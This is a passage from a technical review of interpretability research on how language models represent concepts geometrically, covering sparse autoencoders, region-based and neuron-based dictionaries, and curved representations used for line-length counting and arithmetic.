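Each prompt moved the words in a substantially shared direction. The displacements typically pointed about 38 to 50 degrees away from their average direction, whereas unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees away. The displacements also varied from word to word, and no single direction accounted for these differences. The first principal component, calculated after subtracting the average displacement, explained only 7 to 15 per cent of the variance.

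Some of the variation was related to word meaning. Words with many close neighbours in word2vec moved less, with rank correlations of −0.22 to −0.32 in four models. Words for concrete things stayed closer to the average direction, with correlations of −0.21 to −0.41. These relationships are consistent but leave most of the variation unexplained.

To test whether models share the pattern, the researchers held out a fifth of the words and predicted how each would move in a target model. They averaged that model's displacements for the other words, giving more weight to those that moved like the held-out word in a source model. These weights consistently predicted both the length and the direction of the displacement better than shuffled weights did. Words that move alike in one model may therefore also move alike in another, even though the models' activation spaces have different axes. The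 comparison with shuffled weights does not rule out the simpler explanation that both models represent the same words as having similar meanings.

### Straight and crooked paths

Context also affects the path from one token's activation to the next. Hosseini, Li and colleagues measured how sharply this path turns in Gemma 2 27B (*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, 2026). If xₖ is the activation of token k at some layer, the step to the next token is vₖ = xₖ₊₁ − xₖ, and the turn is the angle between vₖ and vₖ₊₁. They averaged the turns over a sequence and defined straightening as the average at the first layer minus the average at a later one. A straight path would make later activations easier to predict by extending the line. If the activations were unrelated vectors of equal length, at right angles to each other, each turn would be 120 degrees,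 so a path can straighten considerably and still be far from a line.

Activation trajectories for ordinary text straightened most in layers 15 to 25, while those for shuffled text straightened much less. Trajectories for walks on a 36-word grid also straightened more after a long context than after a short one, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Across five context lengths, average straightening correlated at 0.99 with the logits of valid next words, but a high correlation is easy to get from only five points when both quantities rise with context.

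A harder version had 16 hidden places, each represented by four different words. The researchers left some of the possible word pairs for neighbouring places out of the prompt, then tested the model on them. The model still favoured the valid words, and the paths through these pairs straightened too. This is better evidence against copying than the shape of an accuracy curve, because those pairs never appeared in the prompt.

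Question-and-answer prompts gave a different pattern. In a task such as naming the capital of Latvia, the path through the formatting between question and answer straightened as the number of examples grew, but the path through the answer did not change consistently. With riddles, the path through the answer became less straight after eight examples. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models use different mechanisms for continuing a sequence and for answering from examples. The measurements fit that explanation, but the researchers did not alter the paths to see whether predictions would change.

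## Sparse dictionaries, neurons and local regions as descriptions of structure

Researchers found most of the shapes described so far by picking a concept, writing prompts about it and averaging the activations. Mapping a model without choosing the concepts in advance requires a unit that can describe any activation, usually a direction from a learned dictionary. Some researchers prefer small regions of activation space or the model's own neurons, and the same curve looks different in each description.

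### The sparse autoencoder and its assumptions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds an activation x from a few entries of a large dictionary. The entries, called atoms, are directions d₁, d₂, …, usually several times as many as x has dimensions. An encoder gives each atom a value, z = ReLU(Wx + b), and a decoder adds up the atoms, x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

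‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z).

The first term is the reconstruction error. In the standard design, R is the sum of the values, so the second term pushes most of them to zero, with a strength set by λ. A TopK autoencoder instead keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes an early success from 2023, in which a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 atoms for things such as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. In a blind comparison, the atoms were easier to interpret than the neurons.

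Sumedh Hindupur and others argued in 2025 that every sparse autoencoder design assumes something about how concepts lie in the space. A ReLU atom fires on one side of a flat boundary. In a TopK encoder without the constant b, doubling an activation doubles every value and leaves the same k atoms with the largest values, so each atom is active in a wedge that starts at the origin. Two concepts that differ only in the length of a vector, as in the onion representations of small recurrent networks, would activate the same atoms. Bhalla and colleagues, who take up this argument, sampled points around the weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B and coloured each by its most active atom. TopK autoencoders divided the space into wedges and standard ones divided it along flat boundaries, so the borders between the days depend partly on the type of autoencoder.

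### A curve in a dictionary of straight lines

Bhalla and colleagues replace the sparse sum of directions with a sparse sum of positions on manifolds:

x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …,

where mᵢ is a position on the ith manifold, fᵢ places that manifold in activation space, and only a few terms are present for any input. If every manifold is a ray, this is the linear representation hypothesis again. They do not claim that models work this way. They use the formula to find out what an autoencoder would do if they did.

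Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a unit circle around the origin. A sparse autoencoder's coefficients cannot be negative, so two atoms can represent only points in the wedge between them, but three atoms set 120 degrees apart can represent the whole plane. A dictionary with seven atoms, each pointing at one day, would also reconstruct the days perfectly.

| Atoms for the circle | Active atoms per day | Sum of values per day |
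|---|---|---|
| Three, 120 degrees apart | 1.86 | 1.64 |
| Seven, one for each day | 1 | 1 |

The three-atom solution is what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, in which a small fixed group of atoms spans the whole shape and their values act as coordinates. The seven-atom solution is tiling, in which each atom covers one piece. They call the extreme form of tiling, where the pieces hardly overlap, shattering. In the table, tiling scores better on both common measures of sparsity, so optimizing for sparsity favors tiling when the autoencoder has atoms to spare.

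They also prove a condition under which atoms capture a manifold. Suppose k atoms span the flat region that contains the manifold, and no two atoms in the dictionary have a cosine above 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle, where k = 2. If the reconstruction is accurate, those k atoms account for the manifold. The proof assumes an ideal procedure for choosing the atoms' values, which may be negative, so it does not directly apply to a trained encoder.

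The researchers built data with known answers to see which solution autoencoders find. They placed 48 shapes in 128 dimensions at random orientations, using six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, discs and line segments. Each of the two million training points was a sum of positions on four of the shapes. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 atoms, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active, and measured how well a handful of atoms could rebuild each shape's contribution. This score peaked at about four active atoms. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared atoms. With many more, redundant atoms fired for every point and lost their specificity, which the researchers call dilution. The peak's position is puzzling because four shapes take up about ten dimensions on average, more than four atoms can span. When the researchers instead grouped atoms by when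 they fire, the groups matched the shapes most cleanly at 8 to 16 active atoms.

In Llama 3.1 8B, autoencoders diluted known curves by spreading each one across many atoms. Five designs of autoencoder were trained on layer 19, with 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and each curve was then rebuilt by adding the most useful atoms one at a time. The variance explained kept rising well past the number of dimensions the curve occupies, so no compact group of atoms contained it. To represent calendar years, most of the autoencoders had learned some atoms for the last digit, which fired on every tenth year, and others for the decade.

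Goodfire illustrates how this affects interpretation with a curve of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore". "Door" is at one end, near-rhymes such as "car" are further along, and "wire" is at the other end. Rebuilding the curve takes 23 atoms. Their automatically written labels include words beginning with "Hor", the word "Corporate" in titles, and descriptions of right triangles, and none mentions rhyme. Goodfire calls the atoms apparently unrelated, which goes too far, since 17 of the 23 labels concern words containing "or". Someone reading the whole list would suspect that the atoms are related by spelling, but probably not that they represent a scale of how well words rhyme.

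### Grouping atoms by when they fire

Recovering a curve from an autoencoder means finding the atoms that belong to it. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms that pointed in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues object that the atoms spanning a plane may be at right angles, and that atoms covering distant pieces of a curve need not point the same way. They look at which atoms fire together instead. Let sᵢ be 1 when atom i fires and −1 when it does not. They fit the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

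p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ).

The h terms absorb how often each atom fires. Each Jᵢⱼ measures the direct tie between two atoms once the model has accounted for all the others. If there were only two atoms, J would be a quarter of the logarithm of p₊₊p₋₋/(p₊₋p₋₊), where the signs show which of the two are firing. For two atoms that each fire on 10 per cent of inputs, this gives:

| Inputs on which both fire | J | Likely relation |
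|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 | They span the same shape |
| 1% | 0 | None |
| 0.1% | −0.63 | They cover different pieces of a shape |

Atoms that fire together less often than expected by chance are thus as informative as atoms that fire together more often. But a below-chance rate is hard to establish for rare atoms, because two unrelated atoms that each fire on one token in 10,000 would fire together only once in 100 million tokens on average.

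The researchers compared five measures of similarity on the three leading atoms for each of three concepts (colours, days and temperature). Ising couplings separated the concepts cleanly, as did a simpler measure, how often one atom fires given that another does. Cosine similarity did not. Nine atoms are therefore not enough to show that the Ising model justifies its extra complexity. Applied to a whole dictionary, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, along with a group nobody had been looking for, which tracked how uncertain a scientific measurement was. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* reports that in the temperature group, an atom labelled as cold weather fires at one end of the curve and one labelled as extreme heat fires at the other. Bhalla and colleagues regard such grouping as a workaround until there is a tool that looks for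 shapes directly.

They also compared autoencoders of different designs. The atoms matched poorly between designs, but their firing patterns on activations from a single curve were closely aligned. They view the shape as the stable object and the atoms as one of many ways to divide it.

### The case for atoms

Peng and colleagues hold that the atoms are real, and that they appear unstable because the dictionaries are too small or their limits on active atoms too strict. Their theory starts from the sparse sum introduced earlier, with M atoms of which at most K are active, and proves that this dictionary is unique under three conditions:

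- The sum reproduces every activation exactly.
- Any 2K atoms are clearly linearly independent, so two different combinations of K atoms never give the same activation.
- Every set of K atoms occurs together in some inputs, with values so varied that no finite number of smaller flat subspaces contains them.

No other dictionary, however large, can then describe the activations with fewer than K atoms at a time, and any dictionary with the same M and K must be identical to this one. A smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least 2K atoms. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with the choice of a vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement could save a word by naming the pair, but would then need a second word, "no-pavement", to describe a tree standing alone.

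Real autoencoders have fewer than M atoms, though nobody knows M, and they reproduce activations only approximately. A second theorem covers this case. If a dictionary of m atoms has close to the lowest possible error, and the researcher has set K correctly, it recovers every true atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all the atoms ranked below the mth by frequency. If frequency is inversely proportional to the square of rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of m.

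The theory makes three predictions, which Peng and colleagues tested on dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms. They trained the dictionaries on embeddings of 90 million texts from two models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. The results support the first two predictions. About 70 per cent of the atoms in a small dictionary persisted in all the larger ones, and dictionaries trained on different texts shared 26 to 59 per cent of their atoms, compared with a median of 1 per cent for principal components.

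Two atoms count as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, an angle of up to 46 degrees. This is a loose standard, but random directions in 3,072 dimensions are about 89 degrees apart, so chance cannot explain the matches.

The third prediction is that large dictionaries contain both broad and narrow concepts. In hierarchies of letter prefixes, cities and species, the best recovery at every level came from dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 atoms. This counters the common complaint that a broad atom in a small dictionary splits into narrow ones in a larger dictionary and disappears. Peng and colleagues followed the atom for text beginning with "a" in the Gemini dictionaries. For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of examples on which this atom fired.

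| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

If a dictionary has only one atom for the family, a broad atom works best. With a few more, it does better by learning mixtures, such as one atom that stands for "a" and "ab" together, and then no atom fires for the whole family. With enough atoms, it can represent "a" and each of its children separately. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active atoms as the largest, so an overly strict limit on active atoms may be the main cause of splitting.

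These results are strong evidence that a dictionary's contents are not arbitrary. However, they come from embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for comparison with other texts. The curves that Bhalla and colleagues studied came from the residual stream of a model as it predicted text, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing residual streams next.

### What would tell a curve from a family of atoms

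Peng and colleagues suggest that ordinary features with correlated values are enough to produce a curve, even if the features' directions are unrelated. They therefore reject the idea that curves imply a different kind of unit, and report that small sets of atoms recover the curves for dates and colours.

For example, suppose each month has an atom at right angles to all the others, and a date activates the atoms of the two nearest months in proportion to its closeness to the middle of each. A date a quarter of the way from mid-January to mid-February activates January's atom at 0.75 and February's at 0.25. Over a year, the activation follows a closed path through twelve dimensions, turning by 120 degrees at the middle of each month. If the dates are evenly spread, the path still appears as a circle in the first two principal components, which account for 27 per cent of the variance.

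Reconstruction accuracy alone cannot determine whether a model stores separate atoms or a position on a manifold, because atoms with suitably linked values can approximate any curve as closely as one likes. The two views differ on why the values are linked. On the atomic view, each atom is a separate variable, and the January and February atoms are active together only because some dates lie between them. On the manifold view, the model stores one position, and the dictionary divides it into atoms. The uniqueness theorem does not decide between these views, because the January and July atoms would never be active together, which violates its third condition. If data filled a circle evenly, rotating a ring of atoms by any angle would give an equally good dictionary.

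The two views predict different angles for some shapes. If the weekdays lie on a flat circle, atoms pointing at them should have cosines of 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart. The atomic theory rules this out, since any three vectors in a plane are linearly dependent, and it predicts that the cosines approach zero once the dictionary is large enough. The cosines did approach zero for the two-letter beginnings, whose atoms had a median cosine of 0.144 in the dictionary of 32,768 atoms and 0.008 in the dictionary of 131,072. The same measurement on weekdays would be a fair test of the two views. Existing evidence tends to favour the plane for weekdays, because Engels and colleagues changed models' answers almost as much by moving an activation within a fitted plane as by replacing it entirely.

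When a curve bends through many dimensions, the angles between dictionary atoms cannot show whether the atoms are separate features or pieces of the curve, because distant pieces of the curve are also nearly orthogonal. The positions of the atoms are more informative. If the atoms are pieces of a smooth curve with no favoured points, such as one for temperature, separately trained dictionaries should place them differently, and larger dictionaries should divide the curve more finely. If they are separate features, they should appear in the same places each time and eventually stop splitting as the dictionary grows. The atoms for years in Llama fit this second view rather well, because a year's last digit and its decade are ordinary properties of the text.

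### Regions and prototypes

A dictionary of directions uses the same atoms everywhere in the space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the space into regions and give each its own directions. Their tool, a mixture of factor analysers, models an activation in region k as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise,

where μₖ is the region's centre and the ten columns of Wₖ are the main directions in which activations vary around it. Each region is a Gaussian cloud, dense in the middle and stretched along those ten directions. Training adjusts 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 such clouds to make 100 million activations as probable as possible. The description of an activation then has two main parts, a region and an offset within it.

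One region in Llama 3.1 8B's activation space covers genres. Moving an activation towards the region's centre promotes words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom". Moving it along one direction within the region promotes "fantasy" and "realms", and moving it along another promotes "detective" and "spy". Several flat neighbouring regions can together cover a curved concept. A language model judged that 61 per cent of 670 regions shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, but only 20 per cent did with all three.

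Shafran and colleagues tested whether the parts carry information that models use. They swapped selected parts between two prompts and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. For Gemma 2 2B, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Information swapped | SAE | Regions | Region centres only | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 71.7 | 85.7 | 86 | 84.2 |
| Language of a city | 58.9 | 64.0 | 64 | 69.7 |
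| Country of a city | 56.1 | 60.0 | 59 | 67.7 |
| Position of a multiple-choice answer | 64.9 | 80.2 | 39 | 92.0 |

Regions outperformed autoencoder atoms in every comparison, and for continents they slightly outperformed distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a subspace for each task. The region method also needs labels here, because a trained mask selects the parts to swap. The region centres alone were enough for facts about cities, but not for the position of an answer, which depends on the offset within a region.

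A second comparison is less convincing. Shafran and colleagues found 96 per cent of the content of their region-based descriptions interpretable, against 29 per cent for autoencoders. But a region's description has only two parts, and the judges used a different procedure for each method. Regions may also capture less of the activations. When Bhalla and colleagues trained a mixture of such regions, it explained about 55 per cent of the variance in Llama's activations. For their main analysis, they kept only autoencoders that explained more than 85 per cent.

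Regions are also an inefficient way to describe combinations. If a text can involve any of seven weekdays and, independently, any of twelve months, a dictionary of directions can describe every combination with 19 atoms, but giving each combination its own centre requires 84. Prototypes, which are dictionary entries that represent typical activations instead of directions, have the same problem. An autoencoder that uses prototypes gives them non-negative weights that add up to 1, so every reconstruction lies in the convex hull of the active prototypes. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if activations are sums of points on two manifolds in orthogonal subspaces, prototypes that cover the sums well cannot also lie close to either manifold, provided the other manifold always makes a sizeable contribution.

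Work by Thomas Fel and others on the vision model DINO in 2025 suggests a remedy, which is to treat an activation as a sum of points, one from each of several convex regions, so that each concept can have its own prototypes. This may matter because the transformers that Shai and colleagues trained on five independent systems represented the belief states for each system in a separate plane.

### The return to neurons

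A model's MLP neurons may already form a usable dictionary. Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Researchers had largely given up on neurons because many are polysemantic, meaning they fire on unrelated inputs. The usual explanation for this was superposition.

In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the evidence for this was misread. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an early image classifier in whose last layer researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons stood for coarser concepts,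 such as all cars instead of particular kinds of car, but still did not combine unrelated things.

Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles, and estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs. Many apparent mixtures of jobs come from a neuron's history. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls the audit preliminary, and the percentages depend on the cutoff below which activations are ignored and on what counts as one job.

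*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) examines neurons' outputs as well as the inputs that activate them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, although its inputs alone make it look polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap read neurons' outputs with the J-lens, a linear map from Anthropic that estimates which concepts an intermediate vector represents. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that facts usually depend on many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts.

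Neurons are a practical dictionary only if a model can do without most of them on each token. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder atoms. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, then set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many MLPs. This raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a second model could distinguish passages on which a neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

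In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That is an average of about 4,600 neurons in each of the largest model's 62 layers, compared with 64 to 256 active atoms in the autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues trained. The comparison is rough, because those autoencoders discard part of the activation and describe a different model, but it suggests that a description in terms of neurons could be very long even if each neuron is readable.

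Older networks may differ. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, principal components described the activations more completely than neurons did and were easier to interpret. Cammarata's argument about early designs could explain this result.

*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post, distinguishes polysemanticity, the observation that neurons fire on unrelated things, from superposition, which is only one possible explanation for it. Superposition would remain in the residual stream even if each neuron responded to only one feature. A model has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors must overlap.

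A neuron, like a dictionary atom, writes to the residual stream along one line. A loop representing the months would therefore have to come from several neurons whose activations change together from month to month. Someone labeling neurons one at a time could find each of them cleanly interpretable and still miss the loop.

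## Whether models compute with curved representations

Researchers get better evidence of whether a model calculates with a loop in its activations by following the calculation from component to component and finding what each one responds to. They have done this for breaking lines of text, adding numbers and comparing numbers. Patches that move an activation from one weekday's position to another's don't settle the question. Neither do explanations of how the loop arises, such as the finding that neurons that each write along a straight line can together produce a loop, or that the statistics of text can account for its shape.

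### Counting the characters in a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict these breaks, a language model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although it receives only tokens of varying lengths. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one prompt, lines hold at most 50 characters and the last line has reached 42. The word "tin" would take it to 46 and "aluminum" to 51, so the model should break the line before "aluminum" but not before "tin".

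The researchers wrapped varied prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Claude predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability. A linear probe could recover the character count with an R² of 0.985, but the average layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 traced a twisting curve. The top six principal components explained 95 per cent of the variance in these averages.

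The researchers found this curve through a learned dictionary of ten million features. Ten of them respond to the character count, each over its own range. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges widen as the count grows. Usually two are active at once. Adding up the ten features' contributions reproduces the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction, so the dictionary's atoms tile a manifold here. An earlier attempt using only probes and patching had made little progress, partly because the researchers didn't yet know to distinguish the character count from the line width.

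A single direction would store 150 counts badly. Keeping neighbouring counts far enough apart to withstand noise would make the activations for the highest counts far longer than those for the lowest, and the normalisation before each layer would then squeeze the high counts together. Giving each count its own direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise, and extra bends let it keep neighbouring counts further apart.

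For example, if 150 counts lie evenly round a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.042 apart. With six dimensions, the counts can lie on three circles at once, going round the first once, the second twice and the third three times. If each circle has a radius of 0.58, every point is still at distance 1 from the centre, but neighbours are now 0.090 apart. However, the similarity between two counts no longer falls steadily as the gap between them grows. Their cosine drops to −0.44 about a fifth of the way round the first circle, returns to zero about a third of the way round, and is −0.33 on the opposite side. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ripples in the cosines between Claude's count vectors. Word statistics also predict rippling curves, so the ripples alone are not evidence of a calculation.

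### Sensing the end of the line

The evidence that Claude uses the curve comes from its attention heads. A head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, and attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. The activation at a line break represents the width of the line that just ended on a second curve, so a head can compare the current count with that width.

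This comparison needs more than one dimension. If the query held only the count i and the key only the width k, their dot product would be ik, which keeps growing with i and has no peak where the two nearly match. If both lie on a unit circle, at angles θᵢ and θₖ, their dot product is cos(θᵢ − θₖ), which is largest when the angles are equal. Rotating the query by a small angle ε changes the dot product to cos(θᵢ + ε − θₖ), so the peak moves to counts slightly below the width. The head's weights can perform this rotation because it is linear.

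Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this. In the residual stream, the vectors for counts and widths have cosines of at most about 0.25. After a head's query and key weights transform them, the best-matching pairs have cosines close to 1, with the count slightly below the width. A random head in the same layer showed almost none of this pattern. This is stronger evidence than a patch provides, because the order along the curves matters. If the 150 counts were shuffled along their curve, no linear map of a few dimensions could match them all to the right widths.

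One head can't distinguish all the distances, since it produces similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Claude has several such heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs traces a curve in two dimensions that separates all the distances.

The last step, deciding whether the next word fits on the line, is simpler. About 90 per cent of the way through the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in nearly orthogonal subspaces, with only moderate curvature. The word fits if its length is no greater than the number of characters remaining, and one projection can measure the difference. The researchers drew a flat boundary using average activations and tested it on real text. Its AUC was 0.91, meaning that it ranked a randomly chosen case with a line break above a randomly chosen case without one 91 per cent of the time. Some of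 its errors came from Claude's uncertainty about the next word.

Removing the character-count subspace from an early layer had a large effect on prediction only when the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" prompt, replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line, even when the replacement was limited to six dimensions.

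The third test was a "visual illusion". The researchers noticed that some of the counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. They inserted it into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length. The heads then attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted a break. The probability of a break was originally 0.79. Most of 180 other two-character strings had only a moderate effect on it, and most of the few very disruptive ones were also code symbols. The researchers found this failure by studying the mechanism, and the geometry alone would not have suggested it. They did not work out how Claude combines the widths of several earlier lines or handles next words that take more than one token.

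### Circles in modular addition

Researchers began to expect that language models would calculate on circles after studying small networks trained on modular addition, which means computing (a + b) mod n. These networks place each number a on a circle at the angle 2πfa/n, where f is a whole number called the frequency. In 2023, Neel Nanda and others described a network that adds the angles for a and b, a method later named the Clock. Ziqian Zhong and others then reported a different method, the Pizza, which adds their vectors.

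With n = 12 and f = 1, the numbers 3 and 5 lie at 90 and 150 degrees. The Clock adds the angles to get 240 degrees, the position of 8. The Pizza adds the vectors, and their sum has length 1.73 and points to 120 degrees, half the correct angle. The vector sums for all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre, so later layers still have to double the angle. The vectors for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, cancel out, so the network needs another frequency for them.

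Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that these are not two different algorithms. They start from an earlier finding that the input to a first-layer neuron is approximately

cos(2πfa/n + φ) + cos(2πfb/n + ψ),

where φ and ψ are the neuron's phases. They prove that if φ = ψ in every neuron of a given frequency, the neurons' inputs together form the disc of vector sums that the Pizza describes. If the two phases are independent, the inputs form a torus, with coordinates (cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θ_b, sin θ_b). Adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth turns the torus into the disc.

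They tested this on 703 trained networks with n = 59. The phases mostly matched in both designs thought to produce Clocks and Pizzas. Even a network that Zhong's team had released as an example of the Clock formed a disc, with more than 99 per cent of the variance in two components. Only networks that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added or mixed by attention, formed a torus. The designs share a family of shapes, despite small but statistically significant differences. This undermines the main example of networks learning unrelated methods from the same data.

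### The number helix

Ordinary addition does not wrap around, but the digits of its answers do. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent whole numbers with a combination of circles and a line. They model the activation for the number a as

helix(a) = C[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100,

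where C is a matrix fitted to the activations. The numbers 27 and 37 have the same position on the circle with period 10, because they end in the same digit, but they are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 100.

To test the fit, the researchers ran GPT-J on a problem with a different first number and replaced that number's activation with the fitted activation for a. They measured how much this raised the logit of the correct answer for a. The table gives each fit's largest average increase at any layer, as a percentage of the largest increase from patching in the real activation. The principal components and the polynomial had as many terms as the helix, and the "circles" column leaves out the line.

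| Task | Helix | Circles | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 82% | 74% | 37% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 88% | 83% | 39% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 78% | 96% | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 62% | 85% | 62% |
| a mod 2 | 113% | 114% | 102% | 90% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 65% | 71% | 44% |

For addition, the helix works almost as well as the whole activation and much better than an equally flexible polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not have this effect. For division, multiplication and the equation, principal components work better than the helix, so the activations contain useful information that the helix leaves out.

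Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced addition through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert this into the answer's logit. The researchers call this process the Clock algorithm. At some layers, the nine-term helix for a + b reproduced the effect of the last token's activation better than 27 principal components did. The evidence is weaker for how the MLPs combine the two helices into the third. The researchers could not isolate this step, but they suppose that it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

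Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that the same kinds of model instead use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each follow a simple rule and slightly raise the logits of the answers that fit it. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for high performance. For each operation, the researchers matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons to at least one rule. A match required an overlap of more than 60 per cent between the problems that activated the neuron and those that fitted the rule.

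The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even answers follows a rule of thumb, but its response also has period 2 and can contribute to a circular representation. A neuron that responds to answers from 150 to 180 has no such natural period. The main question is whether the neurons' outputs combine in an organised calculation or only provide separate hints about the answer.

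### Adding months as ordinary numbers

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found such a calculation in Llama 3.1 8B, though not on the circle they had expected. When asked a question such as "what month is six months after August?", Llama computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps round the circle of months. It does the same for weekdays and hours.

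They used distributed alignment search to find where the inputs and the answer are stored at the last token. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the subspace for the starting month changed the answer as predicted almost every time. Just after that MLP, the success rate of this swap was about 80 percentage points lower, and swapping the subspace for the answer worked nearly perfectly. The inputs therefore combine in this MLP. But probes did not reliably find a circle of months at the last token until layers 22 to 25. The circle is present in earlier layers at the token for the starting month, where Engels and colleagues had patched the circles in similar models. Their patches probably changed one of the inputs that the model then combines by ordinary addition.

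Feucht and colleagues tested this directly by swapping activations between tasks. When they copied the state for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying in the other direction made it give the expected sum in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month. Sums of 9 and 21 both correspond to September but produced different numbers, so the model had not yet reduced them modulo 12. Even when the model got the month wrong, as with "twenty months after October", the swap produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases.

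The sums lie on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers. The researchers identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the MLP, that write to these circles. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while setting all the other neurons in that layer to zero reduced it only to 86 per cent. The neurons form a separate group for each period, and each group's outputs add up to a vector pointing to the sum's position on that circle. For 18 + 4, the period-10 group points to 2. The period-2 group consists of two neurons that track whether the sum is odd or even, and removing them shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

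The two accounts of addition fit together because each neuron follows a fairly simple rule and the group's combined output has a geometric meaning. But the evidence comes from one model, and the researchers did not study how it converts 14 to February.

Kumar and colleagues give a reason to doubt that models compute with every circle found in arithmetic. They fitted shapes to concepts in three models and changed the activations within the directions that each shape occupies. These changes had about 61 per cent of the effect of changing the probe's whole subspace, using at most five dimensions instead of a median of nine. Shapes that seemed to come from a related concept affected the output about as often as shapes that belonged to the concept itself. Only 46 of 1,330 cases passed the tests for readability, shape, ownership and effect on the output. Even those cases show only that the directions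 matter, because the interventions did not move activations along the shapes and so did not test whether the curvature matters.

### Comparing two numbers

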